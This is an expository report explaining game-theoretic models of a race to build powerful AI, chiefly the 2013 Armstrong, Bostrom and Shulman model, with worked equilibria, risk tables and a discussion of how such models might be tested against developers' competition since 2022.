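# Game-theoretic models of an AI race, compared with the competition of 2023–2026

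## What a race model is and which race it is compared with

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which several teams compete to be the first to build a powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Each team chooses how careful to be, and less care raises its chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, presents an early race model, called "the 2013 model" below. The report later became a journal article with the same title (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016).

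The 2013 model described a competition that had hardly begun. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and other companies hurried to match it. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, came to treat AI as a matter of national strategy. This report compares how these companies and states have behaved since then with what the race models predict.

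### A race between two teams

In game theory, a game is a situation where several parties each choose an action and each party's result depends on everyone's choices. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for one party. In the 2013 model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI first and 0 if the winning AI, whoever built it, causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

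In one example, two teams have equal ability and an enmity of 0.6, so each values the other's success at 0.4. Each team chooses a safety level, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The less careful team wins, and if both are equally careful, each has an even chance of winning. The teams can choose only full care (1) or reduced care (0.8). The payoffs are as follows.

| | Team B takes full care | Team B cuts to 0.8 |
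|---|---|---|
| **Team A takes full care** | A 0.70, B 0.70 | A 0.32, B 0.80 |
| **Team A cuts to 0.8** | A 0.80, B 0.32 | A 0.56, B 0.56 |

If both teams take full care, each has an even chance of winning, worth 1, or losing, worth 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.70. If only A cuts back on care, it is certain to win the race and then has an 80% chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.80 and B's is 0.32. If both cut back, neither gains speed on the other, and the added danger lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.70 to 0.56.

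If B is careful, A does better by cutting (0.80 against 0.70). If B cuts, A again does better by cutting (0.56 against 0.32). B's position is the same, so both cut, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Compared with both teams being careful, this one lowers each team's payoff by a fifth and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 20%.

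The outcome is worse if the teams can choose among more safety levels, each lowering its own in steps of 0.1 in response to the other. At a shared level of 0.8, each team has an expected payoff of 0.56. A team that drops to 0.7 wins outright and raises its expected payoff to 0.70. When the other team follows, both expect 0.49, and either could gain by dropping to 0.6. They stop at 0.3, where the chance of disaster is 70% and each team expects 0.21, because another cut would bring only 0.20. With steps of 0.01, they continue down to 0.03. This is a race to the bottom. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium.

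This outcome depends on the level of enmity. With enmity at 0.2, two fully careful teams expect 0.90 each. A team that makes a first cut in care, to 0.9, also expects 0.90, so it gains nothing, and full care by both teams is a Nash equilibrium. The 2013 model adds differences in ability between the teams, so a weak team may have to cut care a lot to overtake a strong one. It also varies what the teams know about those differences.

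### From patent races to AI races

Economists built models of this family decades earlier, for firms racing to a patent. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, several identical firms each decide once, at the start, how much to spend on research. Spending buys a better chance of finishing early, but luck decides the date. The first to finish takes the whole prize and the others get nothing. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, writes the expected payoff of one firm as

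*xV* / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*)

where *x* is the firm's own research effort, *X* the effort of all firms together, *V* the prize, *r* the rate at which firms discount the future and *c*(*x*) the cost of the effort. A firm's chance of being first is *x*/*X*, its share of the total, and the expected wait for the invention is 1/*X*. When another firm joins, each firm does less, since its chance of winning has fallen, but the total rises and the invention comes sooner. Firms also spend more than would be best for society. Each ignores the fact that its own effort lowers the others' chances, and too many firms enter.

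In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition can push research beyond the socially best level and make it "excessively fast". They also found that firms may take too little risk, but they meant the risk that a research project fails, which hurts mainly the firm that paid for it. This finding therefore doesn't contradict the worry that AI developers take too much risk of harming others.

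In these models, a seemingly minor assumption can reverse how firms respond to an extra competitor. In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the outset, and an extra rival leads each to invest less. Lee and Wilde's 1980 version has firms pay as they go until one wins, and an extra rival makes each work at a higher rate. Vickers cautions that the two results concern different things, a lump sum and a running cost, and that a firm's total spending can still fall in the second version.

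The link to AI comes through Carl Shulman, who developed the 2013 model with two co-authors. Several writers had called for regulation to slow the approach to human-level AI. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, as they argued it had defeated efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability once AI systems design their own successors.

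Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then set out, in an extended abstract, how an AI race would differ from the nuclear arms race. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI sped up research enough, gaps of that size, or much smaller ones, could leave a laggard many technological generations behind. An agreement on AI would also be harder to verify, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, while a bomb needs rare materials and large plants. The danger would lie in development itself, before anyone used the technology against an enemy. The Manhattan Project offers little guidance on that danger, because its scientists calculated that a test was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so nobody had to choose between a decisive weapon and a large risk to everyone.

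The same abstract outlined a game-theoretic model in which the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors, the randomness of development times, the rate at which teams can trade safety for speed, and how strongly each team wants to be the one that builds safe AI. The 2013 model keeps most of these factors, with variables for the number of teams, their randomly drawn ability, the weight of ability relative to corner-cutting, and the enmity between teams. It adds what the teams know about each other. It leaves out a remark from 2011 that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the risk would be most likely to take the lead, and instead assumes that all teams agree on how dangerous a given cut in safety is.

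Adding a shared disaster to the patent race has two opposing effects. It spreads the harm of corner-cutting to parties who had no say in it. Shulman and Armstrong point out that an accident would threaten all of humanity, while the gains from being first would go to the winner. In Loury's race, by contrast, excessive haste wastes money but the public still gets the invention early. The disaster also harms the team that cut the corner, which gives that team a selfish reason to limit the risk. This is why the teams in the two-team example stop cutting corners at 0.3. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms face a common danger and can each change speed at any moment. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. A model with a shared disaster can therefore predict either restraint or recklessness,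 depending on the values chosen for it.

### The competitors since 2022

This report compares the race models mainly with the competition between frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States these are OpenAI, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Whether the American and Chinese governments are racing is disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that the idea of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

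### Checking a model against a single case

The competition of 2023–2026 is the only one of its kind, and nobody can rerun it with fewer or friendlier companies. Its record can provide different kinds of evidence about a model's assumptions, its comparative predictions and the level of risk it computes.

The assumptions can be checked directly. In the 2013 model, the first AI will be so powerful that coming first is what matters, taking care slows a team down, and each team chooses its safety level once. Vickers, following Dasgupta, distinguishes tournaments, which have a winner and losers, from competitions in which a firm's position improves gradually with its own research. Chatbots sold side by side look more like the second kind. If there is a tournament, it is for a later, more powerful system, and that prize can influence a company today only if the company believes in that system.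 Developers have also made a new choice about safety with each AI model, so they have had chances to observe and respond to one another, which the 2013 model leaves out. A prediction may still come true when an assumption is false, but the model then doesn't explain why.

The level of risk a model produces is much less useful. The 70% in the example above came from invented values, an enmity of 0.6 and steps of 0.1. No one can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 or say what safety level a real company has chosen. The outcome of one race would not settle much either, because a good ending is nearly as likely when the chance of disaster is 20% (80%) as when it is 5% (95%).

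That leaves comparative predictions, which are claims about how risk changes when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. Armstrong and colleagues predict that risk rises with enmity, in most conditions with the number of teams, and, to their own surprise, with what teams know about capabilities. Testing these predictions doesn't require an absolute scale, but it does require the other factors to stay fixed, and between 2022 and 2026 almost none did: investment, the abilities of the models, the number of serious developers and the politics around them all changed together. The remedy is to make smaller comparisons within this one case, such as the same company before and after a rival's launch, or two companies of which only one faced a new competitor. Since the safety level can't be observed directly, the evidence has to come from proxies, such as how long a company tests a model before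 release and how many people and computers it assigns to safety work.

Haste alone is weak evidence for a race model with a shared disaster. The models of Loury and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, which contain no disaster, would also lead one to expect companies competing for a lucrative invention to rush out products, spend enormous sums and poach each other's staff. If, to use invented numbers, hurried releases are 95% likely under a race model with a shared disaster and 90% likely in an ordinary market, then seeing them multiplies the odds in favour of the race model by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A memo in which managers shorten a safety test because a rival is about to launch might be three times as likely under the race model, in which case it would triple the odds.

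Even the memo is ambiguous, because firms under pressure also skimp on quality when only their customers will suffer. A company may also skimp because it doesn't believe the danger is real, in which case it would do so even without a rival. Race models differ from both cases because they describe a competitor that believes the disaster would hit it too, skimps on safety anyway, and would prefer that everyone held back. Public statements are weak evidence of whether companies fit this description. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI companies voiced support. This fits the preferences in the table above, but it would also fit companies that want governments to shield them from newcomers, which is how some critics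 see government intervention.

A comparative prediction counts as borne out only if the factor in question demonstrably changed, developers' care then moved in the predicted direction, and an internal document, testimony, or a comparison with a developer unaffected by the change links the two. Without that link, the record is only consistent with the prediction. If the factor changed but care held steady or improved where the model predicts a fall, that is evidence against the prediction, unless something else plausibly offset the effect. Some factors may have changed too little since 2022, or may be too hard to observe, to test the prediction at all.

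## The 2013 model worked through

The 2013 model's comparative predictions follow from a few lines of algebra. The two-team example above gave both teams the same ability and a few safety levels to choose from. The full model allows any number of teams, any safety level between 0 and 1, and abilities that vary at random. The result depends on what the teams know about those abilities, so Armstrong and colleagues solve the model separately for three information conditions.

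### The rules

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, its ability to build the AI, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Every value is equally likely, and the teams' draws are independent. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race, even if its AI then causes a disaster. As before, the winner's *s* is the chance that no disaster follows, and the losers' precautions make no difference.

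As in the earlier example, a team receives a payoff of 1 if it succeeds safely and 1 − *e* if another team does, and everyone receives 0 after a disaster.

The score subtracts safety from capability, so the two share a unit. Going from no precautions to complete ones lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability. The weight of capability, *µ*, therefore sets how much differences in ability matter relative to differences in safety. If *µ* is 0.5, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by only half of what complete precautions take off a team's score, so a weak team that drops its precautions can beat a strong one that keeps them. If *µ* is 10, differences in ability are usually much larger than anything a team could gain by reducing its precautions. Bova, Müller and Harack, who build on the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), interpret *µ*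 as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

Enmity, *e*, is what a team loses if a rival wins safely in its place, divided by what it loses if a disaster happens instead of its own success. So *e* can fall because a team has come to fear the disaster more, even if it dislikes its rivals as much as ever.

The 2013 payoffs already allow for a disaster that is worse than victory is good, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents this possibility as a departure from the 2013 model. The later paper gives the winner 1 and the loser 1 − *W*, or gives everyone −*C* if control of the AI fails, where *C* can exceed 1. Adding *C* to every payoff and dividing by 1 + *C* changes no team's choices and produces the 2013 payoffs, with *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). For example, if losing cancels the whole benefit of winning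 (*W* = 1) and a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good (*C* = 9), then *e* is 0.1, a case of low enmity in the 2013 model. The later model does differ in that chance helps decide who wins and each state can only race or pause.

### When no team knows anyone's capability

In the first information condition, teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues admit that this sounds odd but say it was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations knew what money, staff and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

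Since the teams cannot tell themselves apart, the natural equilibrium is for all to choose the same *s*, and each then wins with probability 1/*n*. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, which is the probability that its best rival was ahead by less than *ε*. Each extra win is worth *s* to it, instead of the (1 − *e*)*s* it would have had from the rival's success, a difference of *es*. The gain is therefore *ε* × *es*/*µ*. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. In those cases its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until gain and cost are equal, at

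*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if *µ* ≥ *en*.

The disaster risk is what remains:

1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en*.

If five teams with an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2 all start at a safety level of 0.5, a team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. A win is worth 0.5 on average, because half of wins end in disaster, so the gain is 0.0025. The cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in five, so the loss is 0.01/5, or 0.002. The gain is larger, so the team cuts. At a level of 0.4, the gain is also 0.002, so the teams stop cutting, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

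The number of teams affects only the expected harm to a team from cutting its own safety precautions. In a race with many teams, each team seldom wins, so its own carelessness seldom harms it, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same.

### When each team knows only its own

Under private information, a team knows its own capability, *x*, but only the range that the other teams' capabilities are drawn from. It needs a rule, *s*(*x*), that sets a safety level for every capability it might have. Bova and colleagues call the solution a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each team's rule is its best reply to the others' rules, given the probabilities of their possible capabilities.

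In this equilibrium the most capable team always wins. Armstrong and colleagues argue that if greater capability lowered a team's chances, the team would discard some of it. A team of capability *x* therefore wins when all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

A small cut in safety now overtakes more rivals than it did when nobody knew anything. Strong teams spend part of their advantage on care, which packs the scores more closely together than the capabilities. If safety rises by *s*′ for each unit of capability, the score rises by only 1 − *s*′, so a cut of *ε* does as much for a team's chances as extra capability of *ε*/(1 − *s*′). Setting the gain from such a cut equal to its cost gives

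*e*(*n* − 1) × *s*(*x*) = *x* × (1 − *s*′(*x*)),

and the rule that satisfies this is

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if *x* ≥ *en* − *e* + 1.

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a level of care equal to half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. A team of capability 0.5 chooses 0.25, a team of capability 1 chooses 0.5, and only a team of capability 2 or more takes full care.

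To get the disaster risk, one averages 1 − *s*(*x*) over the capabilities the winner might have. If *µ* is less than *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is

1 − *nµ* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)],

and otherwise it is

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / [(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ].

Under this rule, a team's safety level never exceeds its capability, even when enmity is low, because *en* − *e* + 1 is never below 1. A team of capability 0.3 chooses a safety level of at most 0.3, even if it barely minds losing. Taking more care would let weaker teams win, which it would mind mainly because they take even less care. With two teams and *µ* = 0.5, reducing enmity from 1 towards 0 lowers the risk from 83% to 67% and no further. When enmity is exactly 0, it is also an equilibrium for every team to take full care, and teams able to talk to each other would presumably settle on it.

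### When everyone knows everything

Under public information, every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues deal with this case in a few sentences, so I fill in the steps here. Let *Δ* be the strongest team's lead in capability over the second-strongest, and suppose the leader has chosen a safety level *s*.

To win, the second team must make up the difference *Δ* by being less careful, so its own safety level must be below *s* − *Δ*. Its payoff from winning that way is then just under *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays only if *s* − *Δ* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or more simply if *es* is greater than *Δ*. The leader can therefore be as careful as

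*s* = *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ* ≥ *e*,

without tempting the second team to overtake.

For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If it chose 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.6, the second team would get just under 0.3 by overtaking and exactly 0.3 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake.

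In a race between two teams, the leader's safety level is limited by how much the other team minds losing, not by the leader's own enmity. If the two are equally capable, *Δ* is 0 and so is the leader's safety level. The teams in the opening example were equally capable, and they stopped at 0.3 or 0.03 instead of reaching 0 only because of the size of their steps.

The argument has a gap, because it shows how careful the leader can be and still win, but the leader may be less careful than that. Suppose the second team in the last example takes no precautions at all. The leader must then drop to 0.3 to stay ahead. Neither team can then gain by changing its choice alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. It is peculiar because the second team would be worse off winning without precautions than losing. When enmity is below 1, the published formula therefore gives the safest of several equilibria.

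The disaster risk comes from averaging over the possible leads. If *µ* is less than *e*, it is

1 − *µ* / [*e*(*n* + 1)],

and if *µ* is at least *e*, it is

1 − *µ* / [*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / [*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ].

### The risks in numbers

The risk in a race can depend heavily on what the teams know. In this example, two teams have an enmity of 1, *µ* is 2, and the capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2. If the teams know neither capability, both take full care and there is no risk. Under private information, the stronger team sets its safety level at half its capability, 0.75, so the risk is 25%. Under public information, it sets its safety level equal to its lead, 0.3, so the risk is 70%.

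If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 instead, the leader still chooses 0.75 under private information because it can't see the difference. Under public information it sees a lead of 1.1 and takes full care. Public information therefore makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Over all possible draws, the risk averages 33% under private information and 42% under public.

The next table gives these averages for other settings.

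| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (*µ*) | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
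| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The zeros are exact, because the rules define a safety level of 1 as one at which no disaster can happen.

Bova and colleagues add a formula for how much the race hurts the teams themselves. Before the draw, each team's expected payoff is the average safety level multiplied by [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*]. In the fourth row, under private information, that payoff is 0.17. If both teams took full care, it would be 0.75, more than four times as much.

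### Four predictions and their exceptions

The first prediction, that a higher *µ* lowers the risk, holds in all three information conditions, except in settings where the risk is already 0. When *µ* is close to 0 and ability hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely fixes *µ*. The most they suggest is directing research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

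Less enmity also lowers the risk in every condition, but the size of the effect varies. For two teams with *µ* = 0.5, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the average safety level under no information (from 0.25 to 0.50) and under public information (from 0.17 to 0.33). Under private information it rises only from 0.17 to 0.22. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They add that such coordination might also allow agreements that move the teams away from the equilibrium.

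More teams mean more risk under both no information and public information, although under no information this stops once *µ* is so high that teams take full care anyway. Under public information, risk rises because the best draw's average lead over the second-best is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as the number of teams grows.

Under private information, the number of teams has two opposing effects. Each team takes less care when it has more rivals, but the winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable, and capable teams take more care. At high *µ* the second effect is stronger, so extra teams make the race safer. This matters little in practice because the risk is already low at those values of *µ*. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when *µ* exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is about 5%. With an enmity of 1, the threshold is about 7.3, where the risk is under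 3%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge. They see a use for splitting teams up only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

The remaining prediction is that a race in which teams know no one's capability, not even their own, is never more dangerous than a race under the other two information conditions, and is usually much safer. This is partly because scores bunch together when teams know their own capability. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the scores of uninformed teams spread over a range of 2, while the scores of teams that know their own capability fit into a range of 1. A small cut in safety is therefore twice as likely to move one of these informed teams ahead of its rival.

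Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity and *µ*, so the abstract of the 2013 report overstates the result when it says that the danger grows the more the teams know. When enmity is 1, the two are equally dangerous up to *µ* = 1, and above that private information is safer. When enmity is 0.5 and there are two teams, public information is safer until *µ* reaches about 1.7. Bova and colleagues confirm that public information can be safer when enmity is low enough.

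At high *µ*, private information is much safer than full information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that if teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, so a dangerous winner requires every team to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ. If teams know every team's capability, a dangerous winner requires only that the top two be close in capability, and that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*. With two teams, doubling a large *µ* cuts the risk to a quarter in the first case and to roughly half in the second.

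Whether public information is safer also depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. In the fourth row of the table, the risk is 0.67 with public information and 0.78 with private. If the second team took no precautions regardless of its position, as in the peculiar equilibrium above, the risk with public information would be 0.83, and private information would be safer.

Armstrong and colleagues cautiously advise encouraging teams to share what they know when both *µ* and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They also note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

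### What the model leaves out

Each team chooses its safety level once, and the race then runs to the end. The step-by-step trimming of precautions in the two-team example only illustrates how teams might reach the equilibrium and is not part of the calculation.

The model also has each team choose its safety level only once, so a team can't reconsider later. The managers of a real project might become far more careful once they believed that their current work could kill people. Learning about their own progress could then make the race safer, because they would also learn how close the danger is. This can't happen in the 2013 model, because all teams already know exactly how dangerous each safety level is. This limitation weakens the claim that it is harmful for teams to know their own progress, and to a lesser extent the claim about knowing other teams' progress.

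The race has one winner and ends when that team wins. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption and list it among the limits of their own work, because a state that loses may go on to build its own system, with its own chance of disaster. The model also leaves out anything that happens before the finish, such as income from weaker products or a small accident that serves as a warning. A disaster hits all teams equally. Bova and colleagues point out that it need not be extinction, and that a complete ban on the technology after an accident would also fit the payoffs.

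The model has no customers, so a careless team loses no sales, whereas carmakers fit air bags partly because buyers want them. It also has no regulator to punish a reckless winner or set a minimum level of care. In the model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but a real company may mind losing to one rival far more than to another. Under public information, the enmity of whichever team is close behind the leader would matter most.

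In the model, teams' capabilities are independent, which is doubtful for companies that read the same research and hire from the same pool. If copying brings their capabilities closer together, leads shrink, and under public information the leader has to take less care to stay ahead.

The prediction about the number of teams depends on the assumption that capabilities are spread evenly below a fixed ceiling, *µ*. Because no team can rise above *µ*, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best ones. If capability instead followed an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling and in which very strong teams are rare but possible, the best team's average lead over the second would be the same with twenty teams as with two. Under public information, an extra team would then leave the risk unchanged. If the distribution had even more extreme outliers, extra teams would reduce the risk.

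Armstrong and colleagues never claimed much realism. A footnote in their report lists possible refinements: fuzzy knowledge of capabilities, enmity that varies between teams, uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes, and a process that unfolds over time. They considered the simple version enough for useful insights. In the abstract of the 2016 article, they write that the results point the way to safer development if they persist "in more realistic models and analysis". They also say that the model suits other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage. Nothing in the equations is specific to AI. A race to build a dangerous biotechnology would have the same solution if a safe success benefited mainly the winner and an accident ruined everyone.

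Later work has taken up many of these refinements. By November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) could treat competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and focus on measuring the size of its parts.

Some of the objections are nearly as old as the model. Bostrom described the same race in words in his book *Superintelligence*, and a reading group on the internet forum LessWrong discussed that passage in March 2015. The notes for the session, *Superintelligence 28*, object to the book's account of precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. They argue that if precautions were only a penalty, nobody would invest in safety, even without competition. But whoever wins control of the world benefits from the precautions taken on the way, and a team that took none would win a world worth nothing. The 2013 equations do include this benefit,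 since the winner's expected payoff is *s*. The notes also observe that in many models competition leads to less safety than one would want, but doesn't reduce it to the minimum, as the book suggests it may. The 2013 model can produce either result, since precautions vanish when *µ* is close to 0 or when two leaders who know each other's capabilities are level, and in most other settings they only fall short.

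The same session included a comment by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was most useful for testing assumptions and inspiring richer models. He particularly doubted that safety and capability are as separate as the score *c* − *s* implies. Signatures on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute suggested that many researchers cared about safety, and consumers might reward ethical companies. If the field turned towards AI that works closely with people over long periods, safety and capability might even reinforce each other. One participant replied that helpful incentives need no attention where they exist, and that effort should go to cases where incentives are harmful.

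That reply may be right about where to direct effort, but the model's predictions are still wrong in the cases Brundage had in mind. In the model, complete safety lowers a team's capability by one unit, and the rate is the same for every team and every kind of precaution. If some precautions don't lower capability, or even raise it, a team has no reason to drop them to win, however many rivals it has and however much it minds losing to them.

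## Whether safety costs speed: repeated races and experiments

Every race model assumes that a careful team gives up some speed. In the 2013 model, that trade-off is fixed. In *International Races for Risky Technologies*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead vary how sharp the trade-off is and examine how this changes the risks that competing states take. The trade-off also varies within a single company, because developers call at least three kinds of work "safety".

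A company that spends three months testing a finished model for dangerous abilities releases it three months later. The company would lose its place if its lead were two weeks, but not if it were six months. Testing delays only the release, since work on the next model can continue in the meantime.

Safety research uses staff and computing power that could otherwise go toward making models more capable, though a richer company can do more of both. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models firms that divide their effort between safety and capability as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

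*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on LessWrong, acknowledges that competition brings some safety improvements, because customers complain when a model is untrustworthy, and once one developer finds a fix, its rivals have to follow. In these cases, a company that neglects safety may lose ground rather than gain it.

Methods that make an AI model follow instructions help paying customers and may also make the model easier to control. But a company can compete hard on reliability and still skip tests for dangers that its customers never see, so an AI model's good behaviour in everyday use is poor evidence of whether the company has taken the precautions described in race models.

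### When care pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that market forces, liability law and regulation all give companies selfish reasons to be careful. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or refuse it. Its maker also loses reputation, faces lawsuits and invites burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers, courts and regulators for years has to consider these consequences, which the 2013 model leaves out.

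Askell and colleagues also doubt that speed is always very valuable. The first company in a market may secure patents, scarce staff and customers who find it hard to switch. A later one can copy the leader's research, see what buyers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some economists argue that latecomers more often do better. The race may also have no finish line, in which case companies would compete to stay in front. They would still have a reason to hurry if the gaps were small, but a leader that was far ahead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

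Askell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the incentives for care look weaker in AI than in other industries. Buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, but they can't inspect aviation software, and the decisions of neural networks are hard to explain. Many of the people at risk aren't buyers. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. A company tends to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

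Both problems are worst for catastrophes. Buyers learn about ordinary faults because they happen often. But a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 99.5% chance of going five years without one, leaving the same record as a perfectly safe system. Liability doesn't solve this, because a court can't take more than a company owns. The company faces the same threat of bankruptcy whether its product harms ten thousand people or a billion. A regulator can at least demand tests before any harm occurs, though it also has to judge the risk of something that has never happened.

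Askell and colleagues treat what remains as a collective action problem, in which companies would prefer to be careful together but each gains by being careless alone. They name five conditions that make cooperation easier. Two concern the trade-off itself: a company loses little by being careful when others aren't, and gains little by being careless when others are careful. The other three are trust, a large shared gain from cooperating and a large shared loss if nobody does.

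### Releasing early or waiting

A company unsure whether its product is safe can also wait and learn from a rival's release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model when firms release an AI product that may prove unsafe, and compare this timing with the timing that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Competition can lead firms to release too early if being first brings a large advantage. If it doesn't, they may hold back to learn from a rival's experience at no cost to themselves, and then too few firms enter.

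The same danger can make firms wait or hurry, depending on how much they earn from going first or second. In an invented example, two firms' products share a one-in-five chance of a hidden defect, and the first firm to release its product loses 30 if there is one. If there is no defect, the first firm earns 10 and the follower 6. Going first is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting for the rival to go first is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, because the follower stays out if the defect appears, so each firm would rather wait. If the first firm instead earns 14 and the follower only 2, going first is worth 5.2 and waiting 1.6, so both hurry.

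Choi and colleagues find that premature release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, even though a firm learns most from a rival's experience when their products are similar, which would seem to favour waiting. They also find that competition can cause harmful early release even where firms acting together would have chosen the best timing for society.

Waiting works only if the team that waits survives its rival's failure and can learn from it. For example, a team can learn from a rival's launch that a chatbot insults its users or leaks their data. But in the 2013 model, the first disaster leaves everyone with nothing, so a team that holds back can't use any lesson from it.

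### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of *W* steps in which companies repeatedly choose between care and speed. In each round, a company plays either SAFE, which costs a fixed amount and moves it forward one step, or UNSAFE, which avoids that cost and moves it *v* steps, where *v* is greater than 1. The companies also share income from product sales each round, in proportion to their speed. The first company to finish wins a large prize.

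A company that plays unsafe runs two risks. If others catch it, it earns nothing that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of disaster is proportional to how often the company plays unsafe, from zero if it never does to *p* if it always does. In the main version, a disaster hits only the company that caused it.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 virtual companies that meet in pairs. The companies tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally try something new, instead of calculating their best replies. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. When two strategies compete, the one that earns more on average against an even mix of both is more likely to take over.

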